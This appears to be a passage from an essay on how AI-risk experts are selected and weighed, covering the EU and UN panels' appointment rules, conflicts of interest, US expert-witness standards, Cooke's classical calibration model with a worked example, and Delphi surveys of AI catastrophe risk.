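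A doctorate is harder to acquire than a confident manner because it takes years to earn, and anyone can ask the university whether it is real. Credentials matter most when the public cannot see the evidence. Christiano complained that AI companies hold the most important information about how fast AI is advancing. He said that three researchers from METR, the independent evaluation group, spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic and reached a conclusion similar to his but could not publish the results. Outsiders can't check that conclusion, so they have to ask who the researchers are, whether they have done good work before and who pays them.

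Goldman adds that one proven expert can vouch for others. If astronomers keep predicting eclipses correctly, it is reasonable to trust the people they train, and so to trust a degree in astronomy. The same reasoning supports credentials in training models or finding security flaws, where results soon show who is competent. It does not yet support any credential in predicting human extinction, because nobody has a track record in it that would qualify them to vouch for others.

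Credentials are most useful when they are relevant to the claim, and journalists could help a great deal by stating a speaker's experience with the subject instead of writing "AI expert".

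## How official panels choose experts, and how judgement can be tested

Journalists can call anyone an AI expert, but governments that set up advisory panels usually have to publish their rules for choosing members. The European Union and the United Nations both appointed scientific panels on AI in 2026, and an international team of researchers writes the *International AI Safety Report* for governments. All three bodies chose people mainly for their past work and connections. None of the three asks candidates, in its published rules, to show how accurate their judgement is, although methods for testing it have existed for decades.

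### Three sets of rules

The EU panel helps to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) covers the panel's size, independence and national quotas, and the Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) lists the qualifications. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out the criteria for the UN panel. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) describes the procedures for the first edition of the Safety Report. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), kept much the same structure.

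| | EU panel | UN panel | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Doctorate in a relevant area, or equivalent experience | None specified | None specified |
| Experience | Professional experience and proven scientific impact; no minimum years | Outstanding expertise in AI or related fields; no minimum years | A range of backgrounds and expertise |
| Independence | No job or contract with an AI provider; public declaration of interests | Disclosure of all conflicts of interest; no UN employees | Contributors' interests should be transparent |
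| Geography | At least four-fifths from the EU or European Economic Area (EEA), normally one to three from each of those countries | Balanced, with at most two people per nationality or employer | Governments each nominate an adviser; no quota for writers |
| Gender | Balance where possible; the under-represented gender wins ties | Balance | No rule |
| Who decides | European Commission | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints | Chair picks the writers |
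| Result | 60 members, mostly academics | 40 members: 19 women and 21 men | 33 writers, plus advisers from more than 30 countries and organisations |

Under the EU's alternative to a doctorate, an engineer without a degree could qualify, but would still have to demonstrate scientific impact, which is difficult if an employer has kept the work secret. Candidates also needed expertise in at least one of eight areas, including measuring the computing power used in training and judging whether AI helps people to make biological weapons, so the Commission was not looking only for computer scientists.

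The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* was broader still, seeking people who knew about AI itself, its uses in fields such as health and climate, or its effects on society. The post is unpaid, which makes it easier to accept for people whose employers will give them the time. According to the UN's FAQ on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The panel's members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, would fail most tests of being an AI researcher, but she knows a great deal about disinformation, which the panel has to assess.

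The effect of national quotas is visible in the European Commission's list of members, where 49 of the 60 are nationals of EU or EEA countries, one more than the minimum. A quota can keep out a better-qualified candidate from a country with many AI researchers, but it can also bring in knowledge the other members lack, for example about how AI works in languages with few speakers. In Collins and Evans's terms, the panels hear people both because they know something and because the decision affects them. The rules don't set a weight for either reason.

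Governments also treated the UN appointments as a political matter. The vote on 12 February 2026 was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the UN's record of the meeting. The American representative objected that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate, but did not criticise the members' qualifications. Ukraine abstained because Russia's nominee had a post at a state-owned bank.

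As chair of the Safety Report, Bengio chose the writers and had the final say on the wording. An adviser who still disagreed with a near-final draft of the first edition could have the disagreement noted in a footnote or appendix. The governments' advisers have varied backgrounds. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* list from July 2025 includes computer science professors from Brazil and China, Sony's chief technology officer from Japan, and a Commerce Department lawyer from the United States.

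Bengio, the chair, is well known for fearing catastrophe, but he picked people who disagree with him as well as people who agree. The writers of the 2026 edition include Kapoor, who expects slow-moving institutions to limit AI's effects, and the senior advisers include Narayanan and Dietterich as well as Hinton and Russell.

### Knowing the models or being independent of their makers

The people who know most about the newest models work for the companies whose products the panels assess. A panel may miss important facts without them, but it may go easy on their employers if they are members.

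The EU's panel excludes anyone who has a job or contract with an AI provider, but not people who had one in the past. Panel members Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton both used to work at OpenAI. Former staff know how a lab makes decisions and which questions to ask it, though what they know about specific models soon goes out of date. Candidates must also declare their jobs, advisory roles and research funding from the past five years, as well as their investments and any relevant interests of close relatives. The Commission can still appoint someone with a declared interest but keep them out of particular discussions or votes.

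A panel member who leads a task can also ask the European Commission's AI Office to use its legal power to demand information from a company, if at least a third of the panel (20 of its 60 members) agrees. The AI Office can refuse, and only those working on the task may see the company's answer. This is a good substitute for having company staff on the panel if the members know what to ask for and the Office is willing to ask.

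The UN allows company staff to join its AI panel. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that governments argued about their own influence over the panel but widely agreed that big technology companies should have none. Yet four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists these members, from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, under France, Germany, Ethiopia and Italy. The limit of two members per nationality therefore doesn't restrict how many work for American companies.

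A company job also doesn't guarantee the knowledge that would justify the conflict of interest. The member from Meta leads research on the alignment of frontier AI, which is directly relevant. The member from Microsoft runs a laboratory in Kenya that applies AI to social problems. That experience is valuable for a panel that also studies AI's benefits, but it isn't experience of training the most capable models.

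Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI have to disclose their conflicts of interest to the UN, but not necessarily to the public. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's first report included no declarations from individual members. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, keeps its experts' declarations in a public database. Tucker and his co-authors added that the missing declarations were not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. Dignum had sat on the UN body that proposed creating the panel, as their article discloses.

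They also noticed that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. Removing company staff from the panel would not solve this, because the companies produce much of the evidence about their newest models.

Conflicts can also come from shared funders. In September 2026, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A ban on employees would not catch these ties. The EU's form might, since it covers research support from any organisation with an interest in the field. But excluding everyone with such a tie would rule out many researchers who study catastrophic risk, because a few donors fund much of that research.

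The Safety Report lets companies comment on the text but not write it. None of the 33 writers lists a frontier lab as an affiliation. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition, and the writers decided which comments to accept. This lets companies correct mistakes without controlling the conclusions. However, companies can choose which mistakes to correct, and the writers cannot make them share unpublished data.

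The three bodies share members, so if they all issue the same warning, a minister should not count it as three independent opinions. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. Maksym Andriushchenko and Charlotte Stix wrote for the Safety Report and are on the EU panel.

### Expert witnesses in American courts

American federal courts assess the method behind an opinion as well as the person who gives it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness can qualify as an expert through "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education". A mechanic without a degree can therefore testify about brakes. But the side that calls the witness must also show that four things are more likely than not:

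- the testimony will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact
- the witness has enough facts or data
- the methods are reliable
- the witness has applied them reliably to the case

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that a judge assessing a scientific method could ask whether anyone has tested it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether they generally accept it.

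*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) shows that a court can reject a well-qualified expert's testimony. A tyre had burst on a minivan, killing a passenger, and the family's expert, Dennis Carlson, blamed a manufacturing defect. He had a master's degree in mechanical engineering and had worked for Michelin for ten years, and nobody seriously disputed his qualifications. His method was to look for four signs that the owner had driven on an underinflated tyre, and to blame a defect if he found fewer than two. This tyre was bald in places and had badly repaired punctures, and Carlson could not say even roughly how far it had travelled. The trial judge excluded his testimony, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision.

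Most public estimates of extinction risk would be hard to defend under a test like this. Hinton would easily qualify as an expert on neural networks, but a judge would want to know what method he used to reach his estimate. The judge would also want to know how Huang arrived at his confidence.

Governments can't copy the courts completely. A court can exclude weak evidence and still reach a decision. If a family fails to prove that a tyre was defective, for example, the manufacturer wins. A government that excluded every unreliable estimate of AI risk would still have to decide whether to regulate. But it could ask advisers how they reached their estimates, and give less weight to those who can't explain.

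### Cooke's classical model

A judge can spot a bad method but can't measure how accurate an expert usually is. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to measure this, which he called the classical model, and described it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Scientists have since used it to study nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets.

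1. An analyst writes test questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not.
2. The experts answer these questions and the real ones with three numbers each. They should think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest.
3. The analyst scores each expert's calibration by checking how often the true answers fell where the expert's probabilities implied they would.
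4. The analyst scores each expert's informativeness, which is higher when the numbers are closer together. Someone who answers "between zero and a billion" is rarely wrong but not much use.
5. Multiplying the two scores gives each expert a weight. The analyst can also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to anyone below it.
6. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' answers to the real questions.

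Suppose two experts answer 20 test questions. Each question has four places where the true answer can fall, with these results:

| True answer | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lowest number | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the lowest and middle numbers | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Between the middle and highest numbers | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Above the highest number | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A well-calibrated expert should be outside their own range about twice in 20 questions. A was outside it three times and B seven times, so B was overconfident. To turn this into a score, let *p* be the expected share of answers in each row, *s* the observed share and *N* the number of questions. The mismatch is

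2*N* × the sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four rows.

This gives 1.36 for A and 9.30 for B. The calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least that large if the expert's stated probabilities were right. Under the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, the score is about 0.71 for A and 0.026 for B.

For informativeness, suppose that the plausible answers to a typical question run from 0 to 100. A gives 20, 50 and 80, while B gives 40, 50 and 60. Let *r* be the share of the whole scale that each of the four intervals covers. The score is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*), which for A is

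2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.2) + 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.3) = 0.23.

The same sum for B is 1.15, five times as high.

| | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 85% |
| Expert B | 0.026 | 1.15 | 0.03 | 15% |

B's narrow ranges do not make up for being wrong so often. Suppose the real question is how much damage AI-assisted cyberattacks will do next year. A's answer implies a 20% chance that the damage will exceed some limit, and B's implies a 2% chance. The simple average of the two is 11%, but the weighted average is about 17%. If the analyst had required a calibration score of at least 0.05, B would have had no weight and the result would have been 20%.

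A and B could have the same degree and the same number of years in the field. The test questions distinguish them anyway.

### Does it work, and would it work for AI risk?

Abigail Colson and Cooke checked 33 studies done between 2006 and 2015. They set the weights using about 80% of the test questions in each study and tried them on the rest. On an overall score, the weighted answers beat a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would happen about one time in a thousand.

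The weighted answers were about twice as informative as the simple average but somewhat less well calibrated on the questions held back. A government that cared mainly about avoiding surprises might therefore reasonably prefer the simple average. In 2008 Robert Clemen ran a similar check on 14 earlier studies and found no clear advantage for weighting.

Luck also affects the scores when there are only 10 or 20 questions. Even a perfectly calibrated expert would score below 0.05 about one time in 20. Whoever writes the questions also influences which experts get the most weight, because questions about computer chips would favour different people from questions about viruses.

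For AI risk, the most serious objection is that suitable test questions may not exist. Nobody can write a question with a known answer about how often AI causes human extinction. There are many possible questions about other parts of the subject, such as how a new model will score on a test, or how many beginners will succeed in a laboratory trial whose results are not yet public. These would help to identify people who understand what AI can do and how much it helps an attacker.

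Testing forecasters on smaller disasters would not help much, because testing forecasts of rare events takes an enormous number of questions. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. Suppose the two groups gave those same chances to each of twenty unrelated dangers. The chance that none of the twenty happens is 93% if the lower figure is right and 54% if the higher one is. If none happened, that would favour the lower estimate only slightly, and a real test would have far fewer than twenty comparable dangers.

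Users of Cooke's model can reply that volcanologists also face eruptions unlike any they have seen, and that test questions show whether someone knows the limits of their knowledge. That skill may carry over to other questions. But in the tournament, accuracy on short-run questions gave little guidance on whose long-run estimates to prefer.

Cooke's model would be most useful for questions whose answers will be known within a year or two. The EU and UN panels could try it with little effort by giving their members twenty questions about the coming year. They would still have to argue about extinction as usual, but they would know which members tend to be overconfident.

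### The Delphi method and 272 experts

The Delphi method is more common than Cooke's and does not score experts. Researchers at RAND developed it in the 1950s to get the benefits of group discussion without letting the most senior or talkative person dominate. Experts answer questions separately and anonymously. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons people gave, and the experts can revise their answers. The organisers may repeat this several times.

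In an early RAND experiment, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but by the fifth round the range had narrowed to between 167 and 360. Nobody could check whether the later answers were more accurate. People sometimes revise an answer because they have learned something, and sometimes because they don't want to disagree with the group.

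MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applied the method to 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. The 272 experts came from universities such as Oxford and Tsinghua, the British and Korean AI safety institutes, national governments, and banks and other large companies. This is a wider range than a list of conference authors would provide. But a list of workplaces doesn't show how many people the organisers invited or how many declined, and readers need both numbers before they treat the answers as typical of AI experts.

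The experts considered what would happen by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. For 18 of the 24 risks, the average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With practical efforts to reduce the risks, the average estimate stayed above 5% for all 24 and above 10% for five, including weapons and cyberattacks, and concentration of power.

"Catastrophe" here covers much more than extinction. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy. A computer failure as costly as Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, could qualify without killing anyone. This 10% is therefore not comparable with Hinton's 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

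Averages can also hide disagreement. If 80 experts out of 100 said 2% and the other 20 said 45%, the average would be 10.6% and the median 2%. Surveys of extinction risk usually report medians, which is another reason not to compare them with averages.

These estimates can be tested soon, unlike those for 2100. If each of the 18 risks has at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, we should expect about two of them to do so. If the risks were independent, the chance that none did would be at most 15%. The chance is probably higher, because a single cyberattack could count under several headings. It will be hard to agree on whether democratic norms have collapsed, but governments and insurers already count deaths and financial losses. If neither reaches catastrophic levels by the end of 2030, that will be evidence against the experts' estimates.
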